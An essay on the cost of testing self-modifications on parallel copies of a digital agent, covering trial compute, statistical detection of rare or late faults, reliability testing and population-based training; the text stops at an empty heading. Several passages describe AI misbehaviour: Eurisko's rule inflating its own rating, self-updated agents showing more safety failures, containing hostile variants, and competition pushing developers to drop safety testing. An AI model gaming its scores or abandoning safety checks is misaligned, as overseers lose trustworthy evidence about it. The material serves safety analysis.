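# The cost of testing self-modifications on parallel copies, and whether competition cuts the tests short

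## What a trial on copies is and why its cost matters

A digital agent is a program that pursues goals by taking actions. Everything that defines it is stored in computer memory, so whoever controls the hardware can copy it onto a second machine. A digital agent could therefore test changes to itself in a way that no human can. In a parallel self-trial, it would make several copies of itself, alter each one differently, run them side by side for a while, and then decide which alteration, if any, to accept.

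Nobody has run a parallel self-trial of a whole digital mind, and most of the writing on such trials concerns minds that do not exist yet. Some authors write about uploads, also called whole brain emulations, which are simulations of a particular person's brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. Others write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program of human-level ability that engineers design from scratch. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on his blog Cold Takes, says that simulated people are not possible today.

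### From copy to decision

The agent starts a trial by making forks, which are running copies of itself that it can change and watch while the original stays as it was. A fork that the agent gives one particular modification is a variant, and the variants running at the same time form the population. The agent should leave at least one fork unmodified, because otherwise it cannot separate the effects of a modification from the effects of being in a trial. The variants work, solve problems, face staged temptations, or live in a simulated environment. The agent then compares them, and adopts one of the modifications or discards them all.

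Comparing forks can isolate the effect of a change much better than any study in human psychology, because forks start out identical. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky points out that a study of meditation today has to recruit many people and assign them at random, in the hope that the differences between them average out. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already noted that experimenters could rerun an experiment on a mind from identical starting points, though the experiments he pictured were crude (the equivalent of drugs, or even torture) and he did not advocate them.

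Karnofsky's essay also describes two ways to adopt a trial's result. Digital people could copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem or a skill, then keep only the most successful version and multiply it. Or they could have one copy meditate for several years, perhaps sped up, and take up meditation themselves if they liked the outcome. The first way adopts exactly the mind that ran in the trial. The second requires another run, on the original, and relies on the original responding as the copy did. In both examples the copies try out approaches and habits rather than edits to the mind itself, which are riskier.

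### The safety that the original provides

An agent that edits itself directly gets one attempt. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on the drives he expects in any sufficiently powerful AI, Omohundro (2009) explains that a change that subtly shifts an agent's goals makes it behave badly, by its current standards, for its entire future. He therefore expects such systems to deliberate carefully before they modify themselves. A harmful change can also remove the agent's wish to undo it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives the example of an upload that relieves its grief by creating the delusion that its dead friends are alive, and afterwards may no longer want to fix itself.

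A trial on copies can protect against both problems, because the original survives a bad change and observes the change before committing to it. But this works only if the original, or something with its values, keeps the power to decide. An agent that keeps only the winning version loses this protection, and a stored backup helps only if someone is still willing to restore it.

The variants also have to be contained. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, discusses "wisdom tournaments", in which an AI learns how it would behave with false beliefs, random errors in its software or hostile instincts. The obvious way to hold one is to run an altered version of the AI. He judged that vastly unsafe, since a software sandbox puts only one small barrier in front of a hostile mind. He tentatively proposed a "shadowself" instead. The original could read its every thought, but it could not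 read the original's. He wanted two layers of safeguards around it, one built for problems twice as bad as expected and another for problems ten times as bad, and he would abandon the exercise if the inner layer ever failed. These precautions add to the resources a trial needs, partly because the original must do a lot of computing to read every thought of every variant.

Karnofsky thinks a copy might go along with a trial because it shares the original's curiosity, because the original has promised it a pleasant retirement, or because it regards all the copies as one person. The original can also estimate the odds by examining its own state of mind, since the copy begins in the same state. These are decent reasons for an unmodified copy, but they weaken once the modification affects its motives, because the original can then no longer learn the copy's state of mind by examining its own.

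### What Shulman and Sotala proposed

The idea of large-scale trials of edits to the mind comes from Shulman (2010), *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. His superorganisms are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could do the same with changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. Finding those few requires many copies, and he considered the freedom to delete failures and reuse their computing power essential.

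Sotala extends Shulman's proposal to AGI. A digital mind with access to its own source code could create "thousands or even millions of copies of itself" to see what various modifications do. Some modifications could cause long-term problems that nobody sees at first, so each copy could go through intensive tests over an extended period. The mind would then delete copies with harmful or neutral changes to make room for others. For changes that affect motivation, he names two safeguards: a formal proof that the current goals survive, or intensive testing of modified copies. He adds that an AGI may be able to modify itself more easily than an upload can, because its designers can build it to be understood and it can read its own design documents.

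Sotala says that copying is very quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware. The only number of copies he calculates is 12,000. This assumes a mind that needs 10^13 operations per second and hijacks personal computers on the scale of the best malware of the day, with each machine a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. He gives no figure for the length of the "extended period", which matters a great deal.

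### Variants, trial length and delay

The cost of a trial depends on how many variants run and for how long. Trial length is the time that one variant runs before judgement, on the variant's own clock. Wall-clock time is time in the outside world, where rivals are also at work. Suppose that *k* variants each run for a length *T*, that each unit of a variant's own time takes *c* arithmetic operations, and that a variant runs *s* times as fast as the outside clock. If there is hardware for all of them at once, then

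- compute = *k* × *T* × *c*
- wall-clock delay = *T* / *s*

Doubling the number of variants doubles the compute and leaves the delay alone. Doubling the trial length doubles both.

Estimates of the total computing a trial needs vary too widely to be of much use for now. Sotala cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that one upload running in real time would need between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second. A thousand uploads running for a year would then need between 3 × 10^28 and 3 × 10^35 operations. For an AGI he cites guesses as low as 10^11 operations per second, at which the same trial would need about 3 × 10^21. It is more informative to compare the trial with the agent's own computing needs. A trial with a thousand variants uses a thousand times the computing the agent needs to run for the same period, and a competitor could use that computing to run a thousand working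 copies instead.

Delay looks easier to reduce. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider it likely that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They cite Hanson's later estimate that doubling the speed requires close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above human speed. On that estimate, a faster trial uses about the same total compute, because twice as many processors run for half as long. A year-long trial at a thousandfold speed-up would end in under nine hours.

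Amdahl's law and the speed of the outside world both limit this. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, *n* processors speed up a computation by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction that can run in parallel. If *f* is 95%, the speedup can't exceed twentyfold, however many processors are used. Extra processors of the same speed will always run more variants, but they may not make any one variant much faster. Hanson observed in 1994 that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and that the physical processes they manage run at ordinary human speed. A variant tested among people or machinery has to wait for them.

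Trial length matters because of late faults, which are harmful effects of a modification that appear only after a variant has run for a long time. Hanson raises the possibility that uploads might go mad, in some way now unknown, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of subjective experience. If a modification caused such a breakdown at a subjective age of about 300 years, a million variants that each ran for one year from a young original would all look healthy. A single variant running a thousand times faster would reach the breakdown in under four months.

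### Better is not the same as safe

A performance test measures whether the variant does its work better, while a safety test checks whether it has kept its goals and avoids rare or late harm. Shulman would test productivity by comparing results, but for loyalty he wants exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct inspection of the emulation's software. He still worries that values will drift with experience, so he proposes having copies consent to deletion after a limited time. That may work for a workforce, but it doesn't help an agent that intends to adopt a change and keep it.

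Performance tests also take fewer resources. Yudkowsky notes that evolution can test ten livers only in ten whole humans, whereas a designer can test a module by itself. A faster sorting routine can be tested without running a whole mind, but a test of loyalty probably requires one.

High scores can hide bad behaviour, as the computer scientist Douglas Lenat found with Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own problem-solving rules and rated their worth. One rule quickly reached nearly the top rating. Lenat's team could not explain why until they saw that the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. They had to move part of the code to a place where the rest of the program could not modify it.

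Current agents show the same gap on a larger scale. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that update themselves from experience, found that the updated agents completed more tasks than their originals in all but one of the combinations tested. They also had more safety failures. In 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents had 1,105 failures (32%) and the originals had 833 (24%). These were stress tests built to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The increase still matters because a trial that counted only completed tasks would have approved most of these updates.

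Stricter acceptance rules prevent some harmful updates but also block some useful ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which safeguards on the choice of updates cut harmful adoptions from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The verdict at selection time matched results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards reduced harm by making the agents adopt fewer updates, without making their judgement more accurate.

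### Whether a competitor would pay

Small risks add up across many modifications. If each adopted change carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand changes with its goals intact. A careful agent would want to run tests sensitive enough to detect faults that rare on every change.

Omohundro's argument gives a self-modifying system a motive to spend resources on these trials, but Shulman describes an opposing pressure. If a small productivity gain lets one group expand enormously, and falling behind can push another below subsistence, competition could force everyone to adopt changes that raise both output and the risk of insanity or altered values. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, agrees that an arms race can reward dropping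 safety for speed, but argues that a leader could still have enough time. If the front-runner is four years ahead and its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, it has four thousand subjective years for careful work. This depends on the rival still thinking at human speed. Once both sides run fast minds, the rival's progress speeds up too, and the leader has only the slack it had before, meaning the resources or lead time it can spare without being displaced.

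The first question is how much compute an adequate trial needs and how much delay it causes. The second is whether an agent or a developer with rivals would complete the trial or stop early.

### The nearest things that anyone can measure

Two kinds of existing system resemble trials on copies closely enough to provide numbers. The first is a group of neural networks that train side by side while a program replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones, as in population-based training. The second is a coding agent that rewrites its own software and keeps the versions that score well. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the general loop for the second kind. The agent acts and receives feedback, a mechanism proposes candidate updates, a selection rule picks one or none, and a last step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice. The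 selection rule uses an estimate of usefulness and a separate condition on safety and authorization, and they warn that evidence of usefulness does not satisfy that condition. In practice usefulness tends to take priority. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) defines the primary goal of designing such an agent as maximizing utility, typically a measure of performance, over its tasks.

Testing an updated agent differs greatly from testing a forked mind. Chen and colleagues divide an agent into its underlying model, memory, tools and workflow, and an update often changes only one of these. In the experiments of *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), for instance, the language model stayed fixed and only an external memory of past experience changed. That is closer to giving someone a new notebook than to altering their brain. The tests are mostly short, scored tasks,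 so they can miss faults that would take years of continuous life to appear. Copies of a whole mind might also have moral standing, and the very large numbers of short lives and deaths that Shulman and Bostrom foresee would then be a further moral objection to every trial.

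## Statistical theory: how many copies, for how long

A single fork of each variant is rarely enough for a fair test, because one run can go well or badly by luck. The tester needs several copies of every variant, which adds a factor to the cost formula. If there are *n* copies of each of the *k* variants, and *T* and *c* are still the trial length and the operations per unit of a copy's own time, then

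- compute = *k* × *n* × *T* × *c*

The hardware may not have room for every copy at once. If it can run *M* copies together, each at *s* times the speed of the outside world, the wall-clock time is the larger of these two quantities:

- *T* / *s*, which is how long one copy takes to finish its run
- (*k* × *n* × *T*) / (*M* × *s*), which is how long the hardware takes to get through all the runs

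(This slightly underestimates the time if the runs don't divide evenly among the machines.) More hardware increases *M*, which shortens the time needed for all the runs. It never shortens *T* / *s*, because a copy has to finish its first day before it can start its second. Once there is room for every copy, a tester who wants to finish sooner has to shorten the trial or speed up each copy, and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up. A tester in a hurry will therefore want to replace a few long runs with many short ones, but whether that works depends on the fault.

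### Ruling out a rare fault

Many short runs work well for detecting a fault that occurs at random. Such a fault might occur, for example, once per 1,000 agent-days on average, where an agent-day is one copy running for one day of its own time. The tester wants to run a variant until it has gone long enough without a fault that a rate this high is implausible.

If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, all *N* trials succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies to small, early studies of new treatments. For large *N*, *p* is very close to 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *N* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate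 is below about 3/*N*, meaning that a variant with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, and it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

A fault that strikes once per 1,000 agent-days therefore takes about 3,000 clean agent-days per variant to rule out. With 100 variants the total is 300,000 agent-days. The tester can divide these up in many ways, and at ordinary speed the trial lasts as long as each copy runs:

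| Copies of each variant | Days that each copy runs | Copies running at once | Reaches day 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 300,000 | No |
| 100 | 30 | 10,000 | No |
| 40 | 75 | 4,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 3,000 | 100 | Yes |

All four plans use the same compute and are equally good at catching a fault that is equally likely on any day, so a tester with rivals and plenty of hardware would pick the one-day plan. But if a modification does damage only on day 60, a tester who runs 10,000 copies for 30 days will miss it. If the late fault affects only one copy in a thousand, the tester needs to run about 3,000 copies of each variant past day 60. That takes at least 180,000 agent-days per variant, sixty times the original budget.

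For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked when a trial reports no harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. A total in agent-days doesn't show how many copies were tested or for how long, since 3,000 agent-days could be one copy running for about eight years or 3,000 copies running for a day.

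The 95% standard is also less strict when many variants are tested. If all 100 variants had the fault at exactly the rate in question, about five would pass by luck. Holding the chance that any of them passes to 5% takes about 7,600 clean agent-days per variant, or 760,000 in all, which 10,000 copies would need 76 days to complete. The test can also reject variants that are safer than required. A variant that fails only once per 10,000 agent-days, a tenth of the rate in question, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 agent-days and so losing its clean record.

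Safety tests of current AI models are often too small for even the basic version of this example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines public sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in a thousand would give none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Reducing that figure to below 5% requires more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest set in the review has 2,100.

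### Finding the better variant

A tester also wants to know which variant works best, and small improvements take many trials to confirm. Telling two success rates apart takes about 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² trials per variant, where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of one pass-or-fail trial. The 16 comes from two conventional standards, a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (more exactly, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7).

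Distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 52% takes 16 × 0.25/0.0004 = 10,000 trials of each variant, and distinguishing 50% from 51% takes 40,000. Comparing the rates of rare faults also takes a lot of testing. The original probably has some faults, so the tester may need to show that a modification has not made them more frequent. If the original fails once per 1,000 agent-days, detecting a variant that fails twice as often takes about 24,000 agent-days of each version, eight times as many as the rule of three requires.

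Comparing two forks takes fewer trials if both attempt the same tasks, because much of the luck cancels out. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, lets the user account for tasks that are hard or easy for both models. If the forks' results have a correlation of 0.8, which seems plausible for two copies of one mind that differ by a small edit, the 10,000 trials fall to 2,000.

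Choosing the best of many variants adds another error, because the variant with the highest score was usually lucky as well as good. Suppose that none of the 100 modifications has any effect, and that every variant attempts one task per agent-day with a true success rate of 50%. After 3,000 tasks, a variant's score will typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points (its standard error). The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner scores around 52.3%. An agent that adopted this variant would gain nothing and would take on any hidden risks of the change. With 1,000 variants the winner would score about 53%, so testing more variants increases the exaggeration. Even when the variants do differ, if their true abilities vary about as much as the noise in their scores, roughly half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is luck.

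The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks and ignore its first score. This uses little compute, since only the winner and the original have to run, but the second round adds another *T* / *s* to the delay. Alternatively, the tester can demand stronger evidence in the first round. *evalci* applies a standard correction to every comparison the user makes, including any the user might leave unreported. A simple correction for 100 comparisons against the original raises the 16 in the formula to about 37 and the 10,000 trials to about 23,000. A tester in a race would probably rather use the extra compute than wait for another round.

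### The price for a human-sized mind

Converting agent-days into a price requires an estimate of how much computing a mind needs. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to estimates of the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough, and found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10%. At the time, a $10,000 graphics card performed about 10^14 operations per second.

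For 1,000 copies that run in real time for a year, his figures imply the following:

| Operations per second for one mind | Compute for the trial (FLOP) | Cards needed | Price of the cards in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 × 10^23 | 100 | $1 million |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | $100 million |
| 10^17 | 3 × 10^27 | 1 million | $10 billion |
| 10^21 | 3 × 10^31 | 10 billion | $100 trillion |

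The worked example's 300,000 agent-days come to nearly the same amount, 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the central estimate. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024. At Carlsmith's central estimate, testing 100 modifications to a human-level mind would take somewhat less computing than one large training run of that year. At the upper end of his plausible range, it would take about seventy times as much as that run. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar than those of 2020, so the prices in the table are probably too high for today. But they also leave out electricity and assume that the cards never sit idle, both of which bias them downward.

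A developer that could afford to build such a mind could probably afford this trial too, at least at the central estimate. Affording a trial for every modification is harder, and so is running one quickly. To finish the year-long trial in nine hours, a thousandfold speed-up, the tester would need ten million of the 2020 cards at once, which would cost about $100 billion. Few competitors could take that much hardware away from other work, even for nine hours.

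Carlsmith warns that operations per second are only part of what a mind needs. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated the brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store every connection, so he had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Each of a thousand forks may need its own memory. Carlsmith's figures are also for a program that performs tasks as well as a brain does, whereas an upload has to reproduce one particular person. The lowest estimate for uploads that Sotala cites is ten times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range.

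### Failure rates too low to test

One fault per 1,000 agent-days is a lenient standard. Aircraft software must meet far stricter ones, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot show that it does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails about once in 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. Running more copies shortens the wait proportionally, but ten thousand copies would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that testers of these expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten.

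A digital agent can make copies of itself much more easily. Ten million copies would accumulate 10^10 hours in 42 days. At Carlsmith's central estimate, testing a single variant this way would take 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the whole trial described above. The tester would expect to see about one failure, far too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Such testing is quick in one case, when a system rarely receives inputs in use but a tester can run them rapidly. If an input arrives only once a month and can be run in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the same requirement takes 16 days of testing. A digital agent might likewise misbehave only in a rare situation, such as when it gets a chance to take control of someone's bank account. The tester can stage that situation thousands of times and skip the uneventful weeks in between. But Butler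 and Finelli point out that checking whether a response was right often takes longer than producing it. Staging also works only for situations that the tester has thought of.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and sees it run without failure for a time *t*, should give it even odds of running without failure for another *t*. In the worked example, a variant that has run for 3,000 agent-days without failure has even odds of completing another 3,000. That is reasonably reassuring for a single agent, which would take more than eight years to run that long. But if the agent adopts the modification and then multiplies into 10,000 working copies, together they will run 3,000 agent-days in about seven hours.

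Littlewood and Strigini also show that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures was 289 units after 40 failures, and reaching that point had taken 6,380 units of testing, 22 times as long. After 130 failures the average had risen to 1,054 units, but the testing had taken 74,364 units, 70 times as long. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli get an even worse result when they extrapolate from the records of six experimental programs to the standard for aircraft. For each program, the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

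Every self-modification puts earlier evidence in doubt. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time without failure. An agent that changes itself every month therefore can't rely only on the failure-free record of its version from a year ago.

A history of safe modifications gives only limited assurance that the next one will be safe. If an agent has made *n* modifications, all safe, and has no other evidence, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to software development methods gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will be safe. That probability is 92% after ten safe modifications, and it takes 998 safe modifications to reach 99.9%.

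*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. However, another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### The miles that driverless cars need

Driverless cars are the best real example of this arithmetic, because their developers run many copies of one program and count the failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no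 higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the minimum, and it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are 20% safer than people, demonstrating it with the usual 80% chance of success takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they are only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries takes 161 million miles.

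By June 2026, ten years after the RAND report, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the report's minimum. It finds 82% fewer crashes with injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer that cause serious injury or death. Detecting improvements this large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar 81% reduction in injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

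Waymo adds up the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. Each release is in effect a new variant, like a modified version of an agent, so the total is evidence about Waymo's cars in general but not much evidence about whether any particular update was safe. Results from a small part of the data can differ widely from the total. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, but in Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles, the rate was 4% above. The miles also come from cars that were already carrying passengers or on their way to them. Waymo uses other means to decide whether a release is ready, then checks those decisions against the crash record afterwards. An agent that used this method would be testing the modification on itself rather than on a copy.

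One objection to the RAND calculation is that it counts only the miles driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers in December 2025, argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so a fair calculation should start from the confidence these provide and estimate how much the driving adds. This is right, and it applies to digital minds too, since a designer may be able to inspect a modification or prove something about it before running any copies. But most of the confidence then has to come from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe before testing that the typical time is close to a million. They hoped that mathematical proof might one day justify such a belief for small and well-understood programs.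 But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

### When copies share a blind spot

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one agent will often fail together. Even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same ones far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. Copies of one agent are much more alike than any two of those programs.

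This can make a test much smaller than it appears. Suppose a tester puts 100 copies of a variant through the same new situation each day for 30 days. If the copies always respond alike, the 3,000 agent-days contain only 30 independent trials. A tester who counted 3,000 trials and saw no failures would put the failure rate below about 0.1%, but the test shows only that it is below about 10%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the copies reduces the 3,000 trials to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones.

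Giving each copy different situations solves much of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini add that the situations must resemble those of real use and occur in the same proportions, or the results will not carry over. If the tester leaves out a kind of situation, running more copies will not test it.

If the original judges its own forks, it may approve of mistakes that it would have made itself. A vote among several forks adds little protection. Butler and Finelli give an example of three programs that each fail once in a million runs and run once per second. The chance that a majority is wrong at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't.

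Shared faults do take fewer copies to find. If a modification breaks every copy on day 60, a single copy that runs for 60 days will reveal it, and the other 99 add nothing. Late shared faults therefore call for a few forks that run for as long as possible, whereas random faults call for many forks at once. A careful agent could do both without using much more compute, since the long runs need so few copies, but it would have to wait for them to finish.

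The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant over a variant's life, which isn't true when a fault appears late. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if the rate changes with time, the tester has to put the system into the state it would have reached at each age and test it again there, which takes even more testing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) analyses AI agents that make repeated attempts from prepared states like these, and its warnings apply here. The results can mislead if the prepared states differ from those agents reach in real use, if the attempts share a hidden cause of failure, or if the agent changes between attempts.

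The reliable way to get a mind with 60 days of experience is to run a fork for 60 days and save it. A tester could instead give a young fork two months of invented memories, but the result might lack a slow effect of the modification. From the saved state, the tester can start thousands of copies and study day 61 as thoroughly as the hardware allows. The next modification may change how the mind ages, and then another fork has to run for 60 days.

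## What populations of neural networks cost to run

Machine-learning researchers already run populations of variants, and several teams have published what the runs cost. The variants are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps, so that the network gets better at a task. None of these networks comes close to a digital mind, and most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2021, which is old for this field. But they provide measured costs, where the worked example had to assume them, and they show which shortcuts save the most.

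### Population-based training

Training goes well or badly depending on settings that the researcher has to choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A researcher can train many networks at once with different settings and keep the best, which takes a lot of hardware. Or they can train one network after another and learn from each result, which takes a lot of time. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a method that adjusts the settings in the course of a single round of training. It works like this:

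1. A population of networks starts training in parallel. Each has its own random weights and settings, and its own worker (a processor or a group of processors).
2. At intervals, each worker measures how well its network performs.
3. A worker with a weak network discards it and copies the weights and settings of a stronger one. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth of the population gives way to a copy of a random network from the top fifth.
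4. The worker perturbs the copied settings, for example by multiplying each one by either 0.8 or 1.2 at random.
5. Training goes on from the copied weights until the next comparison. At the end, the researcher keeps the best network.

In a translation experiment, 32 networks each trained for 400,000 steps on one graphics processor (GPU), and each could copy another every 2,000 steps. A trial, the stretch between chances to copy, therefore lasted 0.5% of the full run, and each network went through about 200 trials in sequence.

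They compared the method with populations of the same size that did no copying:

| Task | Population | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (3D mazes and similar) | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II practice games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English to German translation | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
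| Image generation | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The translation scores measure how closely the output matches human translations, and the image scores come from a program that classifies pictures. The gains range from slight to large and require no extra networks, because both columns use the same number.

Training a population of 40 networks takes about as much wall-clock time as training one, but uses about 40 times the compute. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, that 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains, and that larger populations brought diminishing returns. So a developer with enough hardware can get consistent gains by using 20 to 40 times the compute, without losing time to its rivals.

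Part of this compute isn't really testing overhead, since the networks have to train anyway and comparing them adds very little. A digital agent could reduce its overhead in a similar way if its variants did useful work during the trial, but it would be trusting them with real work before it knew whether they were safe.

Population-based training differs from a careful self-trial in two other ways. It keeps no unmodified original, because workers overwrite weak networks. It also doesn't produce a single modification that the original could adopt. On the DeepMind Lab tasks, networks trained with the final settings from the start did worse than networks whose settings changed during training, so the winner's advantage came partly from its history. To get the same benefit, an agent would have to become the winning network or go through the same sequence of changes itself.

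### When the population outgrows the hardware

A population of networks can train in the time of a single run only if every network has its own worker. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) used five workers of 18 GPUs each, 90 GPUs in all, to train a program that generates speech. A population of five had a worker for every network, but a population of 20 had to take turns on the same five workers and needed roughly three times as long to complete the same number of generations. In theory it should have needed four times as long, and the researchers attributed the difference to variation in a real computing cluster.

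The larger population found better settings, and after the same number of training steps it outperformed the population of five and every other method Li and colleagues tried. But on a fixed compute budget the small population did better, because each of its networks had trained for longer. The researchers therefore recommend a large population to someone who expects to reuse the settings, and a small one to someone who wants quick progress on a model they will train once. A developer in a race is usually in the second situation.

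They also trained each method's best network further on a single worker after the budget ran out, and the ranking at the cutoff did not hold. The simplest method, which tries five fixed learning rates, soon fell from second to last, and the population of 20 moved up to second.

Short trials also waste some compute. Starting a trial took more time than any other part of it, so the average time per training step fell as trials got longer. Trials also use storage, since each one leaves behind a saved copy of the network. The system can delete these copies automatically once it has scored them. That makes sense for speech models, but someone testing self-modifications who finds a fault late might need to return to a deleted version.

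### Evolving the design of a network

Evolutionary architecture search changes which operations a network performs and how they connect. This is closer to editing a mind than changing a learning rate is. It also takes more compute, because a new design usually has to train from scratch before anyone can score it.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept a population of 100 networks that sort pictures into categories. In each cycle, their program drew 25 at random, copied the design of the most accurate, made one random change to the copy, and trained the new network. It then removed the oldest network from the population, however accurate it was. A design could therefore survive only through descendants that also trained well. This gives some protection against the lucky-winner problem, since one lucky score cannot keep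 a network in the population for long.

Real and colleagues evaluated 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, which is about 75,600 GPU-hours, or 3.8 per network. Each trial took little compute because the networks were small and were trained for only 25 passes through the training pictures. The researchers then enlarged the best 20 designs and trained them for 600 passes. An enlarged version of the winner set a record on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and was the first evolved image classifier to beat those designed by people.

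"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" reports five runs of an evolutionary search, which took about 378,000 GPU-hours in total, and five runs each of two other search methods for comparison. Evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning (training by reward), but the two reached similar accuracy by the end, so the choice between them mattered most when a search might have to stop early.

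### Hurdles

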